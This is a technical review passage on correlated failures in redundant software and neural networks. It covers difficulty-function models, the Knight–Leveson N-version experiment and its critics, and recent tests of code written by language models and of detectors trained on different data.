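These comparisons concern a 1-out-of-2 system. Littlewood and Miller also found the best way to distribute different methodologies among the channels of certain 1-out-of-n systems. They found no simple counterpart for two-out-of-three systems without constraints that nobody can verify in practice. A car maker that uses two-out-of-three voting to reduce false alarms therefore cannot assume that the same guidance applies.

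### What the suppliers share

Both difficulty functions so far describe suppliers who work in isolation. Salako and Strigini extend the model to cover influences that the suppliers have in common. They treat these influences as random, in the sense that the car maker might have chosen another contractor, or the contractor might have written other rules.

Let C be everything the two developments share, and let θA(x, c) be the difficulty of encounter x for A's recipe when C takes the value c. The detectors fail independently when x and c are both fixed, but generally not when only x is fixed. If A has missed a pedestrian, the shared network or guideline probably makes such pedestrians difficult, and B used it too.

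Now let θA(x) mean the average of θA(x, C) over the values that C might take, and define θB(x) in the same way. The joint failure probability has three terms:

P(A and B both fail) = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)]
+ Cov over X of θA(X) and θB(X)
+ E over X of [Cov over C of θA(X, C) and θB(X, C)].

The product is again the independence prediction. The covariance over X measures whether the same encounters are difficult for both recipes, after averaging over the shared choices. The last term measures whether a shared choice that makes an encounter difficult for one channel also makes it difficult for the other. If the suppliers share nothing, the last term is zero and the expression reduces to the Littlewood–Miller formula.

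Pretrained networks illustrate why the two covariances need different remedies. Suppose ten public networks are available, and one of them classifies people in wheelchairs as furniture. A detector built on that network misses 90% of wheelchair users, while a detector built on any of the other nine misses 2%. The difficulty of a wheelchair user, averaged over the ten networks, is 0.108. If each supplier separately picks a network at random, both detectors miss a given wheelchair user 1.2% of the time. If the car maker picks one network at random for both detectors, they both miss that person 8.1% of the time, about seven times as often.

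Suppose instead that the developers of all ten networks used similar training images from the web, and that all ten networks have the same fault. Both detectors now miss a wheelchair user 81% of the time, whether the suppliers choose together or apart. The choice of network makes no difference, so the covariance over C is zero and the problem comes entirely from the covariance over X. Salako and Strigini treat a shared professional culture in the same way, representing the blind spots it creates as demands of high difficulty.

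Separate sourcing can therefore remove only the last term. To reduce the covariance over X, the car maker has to make the recipes differ where they share a weakness, for example by requiring one supplier to start from a network trained on footage chosen to include wheelchair users.

### Coordination that helps

The last term can also be negative, and then separation does harm. In the partial-specialist example, suppose that neither supplier can afford to film in both conditions. The table compares joint misses per million encounters under three ways of deciding by coin toss who films at night and who films into low sun.

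| How the filming plans come about | Product | Covariance over encounters | Covariance over the shared toss | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplier tosses its own coin | 25 | 1,576 | 0 | 1,601 |
| The car maker tosses once and gives both the same plan | 25 | 1,576 | +1,225 | 2,826 |
| The car maker tosses once and gives them opposite plans | 25 | 1,576 | −1,225 | 376 |

In all three arrangements, each supplier has an even chance of filming at night, so each channel on its own is equally good. Only the link between the two plans changes. Isolated suppliers fail together less often than suppliers who follow one plan, but more than four times as often as suppliers whom the car maker requires to film in different conditions, because isolated suppliers choose the same condition half the time.

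Salako and Strigini describe a similar arrangement for software, in which a manager lets two teams choose their own algorithms but forbids them to choose the same one. They suggest that a manager could also adjust one team's process during the project to keep it as different as possible from the other's. The common advice to isolate the teams would rule this out.

If the car maker assigns night filming to B without a toss, the car ends up with the same kinds of detector and the same 376 joint misses, but the breakdown of that total changes because the plans are no longer random. The product is still 25, the covariance over encounters falls to 351, and the last term disappears. According to Salako and Strigini, whether two developments count as independent depends on how much one treats as uncertain. Once every shared factor has a definite value, the developments are independent given those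 values. An assessor who wants to credit a project with "independent sourcing" therefore has to say which shared choices could have gone differently and which were certain to go the same way.

### Rules for separating developments

Few car makers will know these covariances, so Salako and Strigini look for conditions under which a change is sure to help, or at least do no harm, on average. Suppose first that both suppliers follow the same recipe and share a random influence, such as a test suite. Replacing it with two separate draws from the same distribution never raises the average joint failure probability, provided each detector's own chance of failure stays the same. Dropping a shared round of testing doesn't meet this condition, because it would make both detectors worse.

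If the recipes differ, the same change is safe when the shared influence affects both channels in the same direction on every demand. Their example is the client's delivery date, where more time makes every demand easier for both teams and less time makes every demand harder. The covariance created by the shared date therefore cannot be negative. When the covariance is negative on every demand, as with the opposite filming plans, the shared influence should stay.

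The hard part is removing a shared influence without changing anything else. Salako and Strigini consider a manager who avoids a common deadline by buying one of the two versions off the shelf. The versions no longer share a deadline, but the bought one also comes from a different process, which may be better or worse than the one it replaces. A car maker that buys a finished second detector to avoid sharing a contractor takes the same risk.

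They found no rule for communication between teams. If one supplier reports a gap in the requirement, the correction makes both detectors better but may also lead the other supplier to see the problem the same way. Which effect is larger depends on probabilities that cannot be determined from the structure of the project. An assessor who follows their rules also knows only that a pair has probably improved, not by how much.

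When the teams are isolated, a 1-out-of-2 system is on average at least as reliable as the single version either team would have built alone, because each team works exactly as it would have on its own. Salako points out that this is no longer guaranteed once the second project changes how the first one runs. If a car maker halves A's filming budget to pay for B, A's detector will be worse than the one it would have bought alone, and the pair will only match that single detector's reliability if B's detector makes up the difference.

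### Shared test suites and shared training data

The closest software analogue of two detectors trained on the same data is two programs debugged on the same test cases. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyze how this shared testing affects the programs' failures. They treat the test suite as a random draw from all the suites a given method could generate. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that testers notice every failure and that programmers completely remove the fault that caused it without adding new ones.

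Let ξ(x, t) be the chance that a random program still fails on demand x after debugging on suite t, and let ζ(x) be its average over suites. If two programs from one process each get their own suite, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they get the same suite, the probability is

ζ(x)² + Var over suites of ξ(x, T).

This is the Eckhardt–Lee argument with the random test suite in place of the random demand. The variance is zero only if every suite is equally good at exposing faults that affect x, which Popov and Littlewood consider unrealistic. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the possible suites would remove the failure on x from every program and the other half from none. Two programs that share a suite then both fail on x half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for two programs that do not.

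Training data behaves much the same way when the difficulty comes from scarcity, as in the earlier example of hand-pedaled tricycles. There are three ways to provide data for two channels:

| Training data | Chance that one channel fails on tricycle riders | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both train on the same 100,000 encounters | 37% | 37% |
| Each trains on its own 100,000 | 37% | 13.5% |
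| Both train on all 200,000 | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Two separate datasets are much better than one dataset used twice. But they cost twice as much to film and label, and pooling them would improve each channel without increasing joint failures.

Popov and Littlewood reach a similar conclusion for tests that are expensive to produce and cheap to run. Developers can run both programs on all the tests instead of giving each program half. Because Popov and Littlewood assume perfect debugging, the extra tests can only remove failures, so the pair is at least as reliable as it would be with split tests, even though the programs become more alike. When tests are cheap to produce and expensive to run, which they think is more realistic for software, separate suites are better. For trained detectors, filming and labeling are usually expensive, while training a second network on existing footage is comparatively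 cheap, so on cost alone their analysis favors pooling the data.

The weak point in that argument is its assumption of perfect debugging. A correctly judged new test case never makes a program worse in their model, but a wrongly labeled training example can make a detector worse. Popov and Littlewood suggest a way to represent such errors. They treat an incorrect instruction that a manager sends to every team as a shared test suite that turns successes into failures. An incorrect rule in a pooled dataset would likewise teach both detectors to ignore the same people. The case for separate data therefore rests more on mistakes in the data than on gaps in it. Separate data protects against only some of those mistakes, though, because two suppliers who label separately may still follow the same incorrect rule.

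With forced diversity, the effect of a shared test suite depends on a covariance, which is positive if the suites that work well for A's programs also work well for B's. Popov and Littlewood could not establish when it would be negative and doubted that it would be in practice, since the same tests act on the same possible programs. If it were negative, the cheaper arrangement, one suite for both programs, would also produce the more reliable pair.

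They also analyze back-to-back testing, in which developers run both programs on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs disagree. This takes little effort because nobody has to work out the correct answers in advance. In the worst case, however, the programs give the same wrong answer whenever both fail, so the comparison never reveals a joint failure. Debugging then improves each program only on inputs where the other was already right, which makes each program more reliable but not the system. Eventually the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs.

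A car maker would face the same problem if it searched its footage for moments when the two detectors disagree and labeled only those. If the detectors report only whether a pedestrian is present, they give identical outputs whenever they miss the same person, so the worst case is the normal one. The search would find every pedestrian that one detector saw and the other missed, but none of the pedestrians that both missed, which are the only ones that matter for a 1-out-of-2 system. To find those, people would have to label footage without using either detector. With those labels, the car maker could direct B's next round of filming toward the conditions in which A fails, to reduce the covariance over encounters directly.

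## Experiments with independently written programs

The two models don't determine how far failures depart from independence, which can only be measured by counting real failures. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment designed to do this. It tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system follows the majority of their outputs.

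### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

The specification described a simple anti-missile system. A program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then uses the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier team at the Research Triangle Institute had found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to anyone. Ambiguity would have been the most obvious reason for separate programmers to make the same mistakes.

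Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. The experimenters told them not to discuss the project but let them consult any reference work, as programmers at two separate companies might. The versions still had some common influences. When a student's question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the correction. Everyone also had to use the same supplied function to compare real numbers, so that rounding differences would not look like failures.

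Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment, because a single shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them, an effect that Popov and Littlewood later analyzed. All 27 versions then ran on the same one million random inputs, each representing an unusual radar event. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about 20 years of operation. The correct answers came from a 28th program that had already run several million tests. A fault in that program would have made nearly all the versions appear to fail together, but no more than eight failed on any one input.

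A version counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, but 240 of these were intermediate results used to reach the launch decision. Some of the joint failures may therefore have left the decision correct.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, the average version failed on 702 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. On 1,255 inputs, more than one version failed. Knight and Leveson calculated the probability that two or more versions would fail on the same input if they failed independently at these rates. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* gives the resulting expected count as 127 inputs. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

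### How much a second version helped

Unlike the rejection of the independence hypothesis alone, the published counts let a designer estimate how much a second channel improves reliability. They give the number of inputs on which exactly two versions failed (551), three (343), four (242) and so on. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two versions failed together on 13 inputs in a million, about 36 times the 0.36 predicted by the product rule, which assumes independence.

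Yet the average pair, run as a 1-out-of-2 system, would have failed 54 times less often than the average single version, compared with about 1,900 times less often if failures were independent. Adding a third version would have cut the joint failures from 13 to 1.1 per million, a factor of 12. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts this diminishing return. The experiment does not prove that redundant software is useless, and Knight and Leveson wrote that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions.

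The results also resemble the hypothetical population that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable for real software. About 98.4% of inputs caused no version to fail, and no input caused more than eight of the 27 versions (30%) to fail.

Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed together. At the other extreme, Irvine's version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that Virginia's version 8 failed on. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Two of the nine Virginia programs were involved in 90% of the joint failures between the universities.

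Separating the programmers did little by itself to reduce coincident failures. The universities were 3,000 miles apart and used different computers and compilers, but pairs with one program from each university still failed together on 10.9 inputs per million, compared with 14.7 for pairs from the same university. With so few programs and so much variation between pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

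### What the programmers got wrong

The experimenters found 45 faults in the 27 versions, and about half of the faults occurred in more than one program. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Another shared fault was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do when the angle at the chosen point is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the first mistake to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the second to a poor grasp of geometry, and blamed neither on the specification.

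Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs that contained it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first also failed. How much the failures overlapped depended on how each program used the faulty calculation.

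*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures back to the code and also found programs whose errors looked logically unrelated but whose failures coincided. Their explanation was that certain inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution, so the same input can expose different mistakes by different programmers. This is close to the idea of a difficulty function, which treats difficulty as a property of the input rather than of any particular mistake. The programmers also gave strikingly similar answers to a questionnaire about the hardest parts of the problem, which fits this explanation. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce such faults.

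For the car maker, then, inspecting two detectors for common flaws is a poor substitute for running both on the same labeled encounters.

### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that the programs came from a "casual programming process" carried out by a class of students, with too little testing and on too small a problem, and that their own, more disciplined experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered both arguments in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

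The Virginia and Irvine programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, whereas 18 programs from an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27% of theirs, although some of the UCLA inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests. Experienced programmers also had coincident failures. An Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

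The complaint about scale concerned diversity as much as size. The critics said that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for programs to differ, whereas their own ran to 64 pages. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because they had removed everything about how to solve the problem, while the UCLA document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, and the UCLA team had admitted to overspecifying part of the design. More generally, a system that votes on intermediate results needs every version to compute the same ones, so the voting itself limits how the versions can differ.

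One objection was that two programs giving different wrong answers on the same input should not count as a failure of the whole system, because a voter can detect the disagreement. The reply was that a system has failed if it produces no answer when it needs one. This issue hardly arises for the two pedestrian detectors, because each can miss a person in only one way.

The claim of different results was weak. The UCLA team had written six versions in six programming languages and reported that identical faults were rare, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But the team had not tested whether failures coincided, which can't be determined by counting identical faults, as in the cosine example. Its test also used only 1,000 inputs, too few to show much. At the rates measured on the anti-missile programs, six versions would produce about 0.2 joint failures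 over that many inputs. Two of the five faults that testing exposed after acceptance formed another identical pair, which may mean that testing removes individual mistakes more readily than shared ones.

An experiment with methods close to UCLA's tested the criticism better. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) analyzed 20 versions of an aerospace program, written and certified by 60 programmers from four universities. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. According to figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, this experiment also rejected independence after 921,000 inputs. An average version failed on 0.6% of inputs and an average majority of three on about 0.02%. If the versions had been equally reliable and independent, the majority would have failed on roughly 0.01%. The excess is much smaller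 than in the anti-missile experiment, though the comparison is rough because the figures are rounded to one digit.

Some of the criticism still holds. All these programmers were students or worked in university teams, and every program was small by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications. However, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence, and so using the product rule, at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. The critics' hope that a stricter process would restore independence therefore remained a conjecture, and nobody could have confirmed it at those rates.

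### The same specification given to AI systems

The expense of hiring 27 teams limited such experiments for decades. Coding agents, language models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, have made them cheap to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked each combination for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the same million random inputs.

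Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence. That ratio understates the problem for a two-channel system, because it counts an input on which 18 programs fail the same as one on which two fail, and because most of the expected 115 comes from a single poor program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The published totals agree exactly with a pattern in which 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on ten more. Counting pairs of programs under that pattern gives the following comparison.

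| | Students' programs | AI systems' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million inputs, average program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures per million, average pair | 13 | 57 |
| Joint failures per million if independent | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 (30%) | 18 (38%) |
| Failures per million, average majority of three | 37 | 131 |

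The AI systems' programs were individually better than the students', but their pairs were worse. Adding a second program cut failures by a factor of 54 for the students and about seven for the AI systems. The average pair failed together about 550 times as often as independence predicts. Most pairs of AI programs (86%) had no joint failures, but those that did fail together usually had all their failures in common.

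The dominant fault was again geometric. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same when the points form a triangle with no obtuse angle. When there is an obtuse angle, the smallest enclosing circle is smaller and has the longest side as its diameter, so a faulty program may wrongly decide that the points do not fit in a circle of a given size. A rarer fault came from a real ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which affected the answer only because the supplied comparison function had limited precision. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that is hard to accept for the circle fault, which they describe as a geometric shortcut that gives the wrong circle.

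Using different languages or agent systems reduced identical failures only slightly. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 40 of 64 pairs (63%) in the same language. Mixing agent systems had a similar effect, with 55% of mixed pairs failing identically, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. Choosing the right agent mattered more. None of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so no pair containing one failed jointly, but a Codex program alone did equally well.

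Taking the majority vote of three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting the one poor program. Without that program, the average single program failed 173 times and the average trio about 136 times, a reduction of roughly a fifth. On the 419 difficult inputs, more than a third of the programs were wrong, so a majority vote among three could not help much.

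### Contest problems

An experiment with one specification cannot show whether the pattern is general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, after removing those that almost all or almost none of the models solved. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages under three prompting styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers excluded the solutions that failed three basic tests, about 41% of the total, and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases per problem, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

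For each pair of programs, the team compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures had been spread randomly across the tests. The average overlap was 2.04 standard deviations above the expected number on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. About 66% of pairs showed a statistically significant excess on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases.

The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters little for whether a second channel helps. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, separately built versions fail together because some inputs are harder than others, so the excess of joint failures is real whether two programs share a mistake or just meet the same hard test. But the size of the excess can't be generalized, because people chose the edge cases for their awkwardness and there is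 no demand profile to show how often they would occur.

The kind of difference mattered here too. The team measured the reliability gain from a majority vote of three programs as a fraction of the gain the vote would give if the programs failed independently.

| What varies between the three programs | Programs share it | Programs differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
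| Prompting style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Asking for unconventional solutions had little effect. Using different models helped more, though some combinations were much better than others, and the least correlated pair had a correlation of 0.59. The absolute gains were small, with the average chance of passing every test for a problem rising from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. No mixture beat the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone and 0.97 with its strongest partner. Like the car maker with one clearly better supplier, a developer can lose reliability by adding a weaker model for the sake of difference.

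The team also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. On another, the programs ran out of time because they used a long series of steps instead of a direct formula, and four models wrote 209 of the 254 such solutions. A few common errors therefore caused patterns of failure that looked varied, unlike in the students' programs, where unrelated errors caused failures that coincided.

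### Shared specifications and shared training text

Neither AI experiment can show why the programs fail together, because the versions shared more than the problem. In each experiment, all the versions were written from the same specification. In the anti-missile experiment, they also received the same 15 worked examples and the same comparison function. The models were trained on overlapping collections of text, and several were successive releases by one company. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, recalls that Knight and Leveson attributed their result to people having been taught much the same things, and suspects that language models have a similar weakness.

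Such an experiment cannot separate the two covariances in Salako and Strigini's extended model, one over inputs and one over shared influences. The circle fault could reflect either one. Students also made geometry errors, which suggests that the geometry is inherently difficult. But if a faulty shortcut is common in code on the web, models trained on that code may all have learned it, while a model trained on other text might not have. Separating these explanations would require models trained on substantially different text, and changing the language or the agent system is not enough.

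Nogueira and colleagues considered whether the models had seen the contest problems, which date from 2021, in training. They doubt that memorized solutions explain the overlap in failures, because the strongest models should have memorized the most but had the least correlated failures. This leaves open whether models learn to make the same mistakes from the same text.

Shape of Code notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing the same mistakes in different programs, but that no published study known to its author has tested the idea. An early UCLA experiment used three specifications in three notations, but one person wrote them all, so Knight and Leveson considered the difference merely one of syntax.

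### From programs to trained detectors

This gap matters for the car maker because its suppliers each write much of their own specification through the examples they collect and label. None of the experiments above tested that arrangement. They show that programs written separately to a common specification fail together much more often than independence predicts, but not how much of the excess would disappear if the specifications were separate too.

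Failures could be a worse problem for perception models than they were for programs, for two reasons. First, a camera image may lack the information needed for the right answer, as with the child behind the parked van. Every radar input contained that information, and at least 19 of the 27 student programs got each one right. Second, a fault in a perception model is harder to repair. Knight and Leveson corrected all 45 faults found in the programs, but a supplier who finds a pedestrian that the network missed has no faulty line to rewrite and must retrain the network, which may change its behavior elsewhere.

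Perception also has no counterpart to the 28th program, the trusted program that computed a million correct answers for the anti-missile problem. No program can determine as reliably whether a shape at dusk is a person, so the answers have to come from people or other sensors, whose mistakes distort the count of joint failures.

The experiment's method transfers better than its numbers do. Joint failures were 36 times as frequent as independence would predict, but that factor comes from one set of student programs on one random distribution of inputs. The factor for the AI systems on the same specification was about 550, so the ratio is unstable. Anyone who trains many detectors can count joint failures the same way on labeled encounters, and can also see which encounters are responsible for them.

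## Experiments that give each network different training data

Training a second neural network takes only data and computing, whereas a second programming team costs as much as the first. Partridge and Sharkey (1994) therefore proposed, in *Neural computing for software reliability*, using trained networks as the versions in a redundant system. They hoped that networks trained in different ways would not share faults the way independently written programs do.

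Researchers can test whether different training data reduces shared failures by training two networks, changing one thing in the second one's training, and counting the inputs on which both fail. In Salako and Strigini's three-part formula, such a change may lower the covariance over inputs or the covariance over what the networks share. It can still increase joint failures if it makes the networks worse and so raises the product of their failure probabilities.

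### Networks that share all their training data

Two networks trained on the same examples can still differ because training starts from random weights. Gottschalk and colleagues measured this effect on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of animals and machines. They used small networks with two convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, their failures had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on photographs. Adding a third convolutional layer to one network left the correlations at 0.71 and 0.74. Drawing its starting weights from a different probability distribution had just as little effect.

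Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, compared more varied networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They published how often each pair of networks agreed, from which the number of joint failures can be calculated. Two convolutional networks with different numerical precision misread 42 and 49 of the test images. Both networks misread 24 of the same images, compared with the 0.2 expected if they failed independently.

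Replacing the network that made 49 errors with one that has no convolutional layers lowers the failure correlation from 0.53 to 0.30. The replacement makes 160 errors and shares 25 of them with the remaining network, so the pair fails together as often as before. The correlation falls only because the replacement makes many extra errors on digits that the other network classifies correctly.

Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, varied the learning method and kept the training data the same. He trained a convolutional network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest possible margin) to read digits. The best of the three misread 109 of the 10,000 test digits. All three misread 66 of those 109, so both of the other models failed in about 60% of the cases where the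 best one did.

Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, sort sets of networks into four levels of diversity. At the top level no two networks fail on the same test input, and at the bottom level some inputs make every network fail. A 1-out-of-n system fails only at the bottom level, and all the sets of networks described above belong there. So do five networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained separately on the same letters. Each misread about 9% of the test letters, and all five misread the same 4% or so. If they had failed independently, all five would have misread only a few letters in a million. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, object that a single input that every network gets wrong puts an otherwise good set at the bottom level, and suggest reporting what share of the test inputs falls at each level.

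Larger differences in architecture can matter more than an extra layer. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* compares networks with tens of millions of parameters on ImageNet, including transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, and convolutional networks. Differences in architecture produced more diversity than other methods on every measure. They also changed which conditions were difficult. A convolutional network and a transformer of similar size each classified about 83% of ordinary images correctly. When the researchers drew lines across the images, accuracy fell to 52% for the convolutional network and 64% for the transformer.

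The two networks therefore have different difficulty functions, as forced diversity requires. However, the researchers formed 364 trios from 14 such models, and most trios did worse under majority voting than their best member did alone. Trios whose members disagreed more also tended to gain less from voting.

### Separate samples from one collection

Gottschalk and colleagues also split each collection's training images into two halves and trained one network on each. This lowered the failure correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on letters and from about 0.73 to 0.65 on photographs. As before, also varying the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference.

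A correlation alone does not show how often both networks fail, so the last three columns of the table apply the formula p² + ρ·p(1 − p) to the published averages. In the rows for separate halves, the paired networks also differed in architecture and starting weights.

| Images | Training data | Failures per network | ρ | Product | Covariance | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
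| Letters | Separate halves | 10.4% | 0.58 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| Photographs | Same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 7.7% | 14.6% | 22.3% |
| Photographs | Separate halves | 33.7% | 0.65 | 11.4% | 14.5% | 25.9% |

Training the networks on separate halves of the data did not reduce joint failures. The joint failure rate stayed at 6.5% on letters and rose from about 22% to 26% on photographs. The covariance hardly changed, but the product of the networks' failure rates rose because each network became less accurate. The correlation fell mainly because it is the covariance divided by p(1 − p), which grows as the failure rate p rises toward one half.

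The loss of accuracy is hard to explain. Gottschalk and colleagues state that every network trained on only half of the data, so that pairs sharing data would not have twice as much to learn from. But a network's accuracy cannot depend on what its partner trained on, so the two kinds of pair should have been equally accurate. The gap of six percentage points on photographs is more than ten times the variation between repeated runs. One possible explanation is that the pairs with the same data trained on all of it. In that case the experiment compares pooling data with splitting it, as in the earlier example of tricycle riders, and pooling did as well on letters and better on photographs.

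A fairer test of separate data would hold individual accuracy fixed. If the less accurate networks had shared their data, with the same correlation as the sharing pairs in the table, their joint failure rate would have been 7.7% on letters rather than 6.5%, and 27.7% on photographs rather than 25.9%. On that assumption, separate data prevents about one in six joint failures on letters and one in fifteen on photographs.

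The small gain is unsurprising, because two random halves of one collection are almost exactly what the Eckhardt–Lee model describes, two draws from a single development process. Splitting the data can remove only the covariance that comes from sharing a sample. Both halves contain nearly the same mixture of handwriting, so an unusual way of writing a "g" is rare in both. The remaining covariance, 5.4% on letters and 14.5% on photographs, estimates how much difficulty varies from image to image.

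Doran and Reif ran a similar test with digits. They trained two copies of a convolutional network on 30,000 images each and added their outputs. Across three levels of numerical precision, the pairs made 43, 50 and 43 errors on the 10,000 test digits. Single networks trained on all 60,000 images made 42, 49 and 39. Pairs of networks with different precision, both trained on all the images, made 34 to 37. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that splitting the data works better than pooling it.

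Like the estimates by Jiang and colleagues, these experiments use data from one collection with one set of labels. Footage from different streets could lower the covariance over encounters if each supplier covered conditions that the other missed. It could also raise the product of the two failure rates, because a supplier who films mainly in Porto will probably build a worse detector for Lyon.

### Does difficulty explain the correlation?

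Gottschalk and colleagues then asked whether the failures would become independent among images of similar difficulty. They measured difficulty by softmax entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many answers and low when it puts most of it on one. For each image they added the two networks' entropies, then used the sums to sort the images into eight groups of equal size.

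The failures remained correlated in every group. For networks trained on separate data, the correlation was close to 1 in the group where the networks were most confident, and fell to 0.27 on letters and 0.23 on photographs where they were least confident. Statistical tests still rejected independence.

These results are consistent with the assumption in the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models that two isolated versions fail independently on any fixed input, because a group contains thousands of images whose difficulties can differ widely. Suppose that half the images in a group have a difficulty of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Two networks that fail independently on each image would then both fail on 41% of the group, not the 25% expected if their failures were independent across the group. The correlation between their failures within the group would be 0.64.

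Entropy is also a poor measure of difficulty because it comes from the same two networks whose failures are being compared. A network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, especially if an image is mislabeled or looks exactly like another letter. When both networks are very confident, they also usually give the same answer. Grouping images by joint confidence therefore selects images that both networks are likely to get right or both are likely to get wrong, which may explain correlations close to 1.

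A proper test of the assumption would keep the image fixed and vary the networks. A researcher would train many pairs of networks and, for each image, compare the share of pairs in which both networks fail with the square of the share of networks that fail. If the two networks in each pair have separate random data and starting weights, the two figures should match apart from chance. If they differ by more than chance, the networks have something in common, such as a shared sample or a pretrained model.

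### Training sets and networks chosen to differ

The Littlewood–Miller model implies that developers should look for recipes with different difficulty functions, and researchers tried this on neural networks in the 1990s. Brown and colleagues review experiments in which Derek Partridge trained networks on synthetic datasets of more than 150,000 examples. Varying the type of network produced the most diversity, followed by the structure of the training set, the number of hidden units (those between input and output), and the random starting weights. Partridge (1996), in *Network Generalization Differences Quantified*, describes the effects of starting weights and hidden units as similar.

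Partridge's ranking fits the more recent results. Adding a layer, like changing the number of hidden units, alters a network's size but leaves its way of processing an image much the same. Gottschalk and colleagues found that such a change mattered less than separate data. Convolutional networks and transformers differ in kind, and Partridge ranked differences in kind above differences in data. But he was ranking sources of diversity, which can also be sources of errors.

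In *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1997), Partridge and Yates used 20,000 images of letters in 20 fonts, each reduced to 16 numerical features. Under varied conditions, they trained 132 networks, which were either multilayer perceptrons, which pass weighted sums of the features from layer to layer, or radial basis function networks, which respond to how close an input lies to certain reference points. They then looked for a combination of nine networks that failed on different letters, rather than trying to make each network different in advance. They had developed this approach in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1996).

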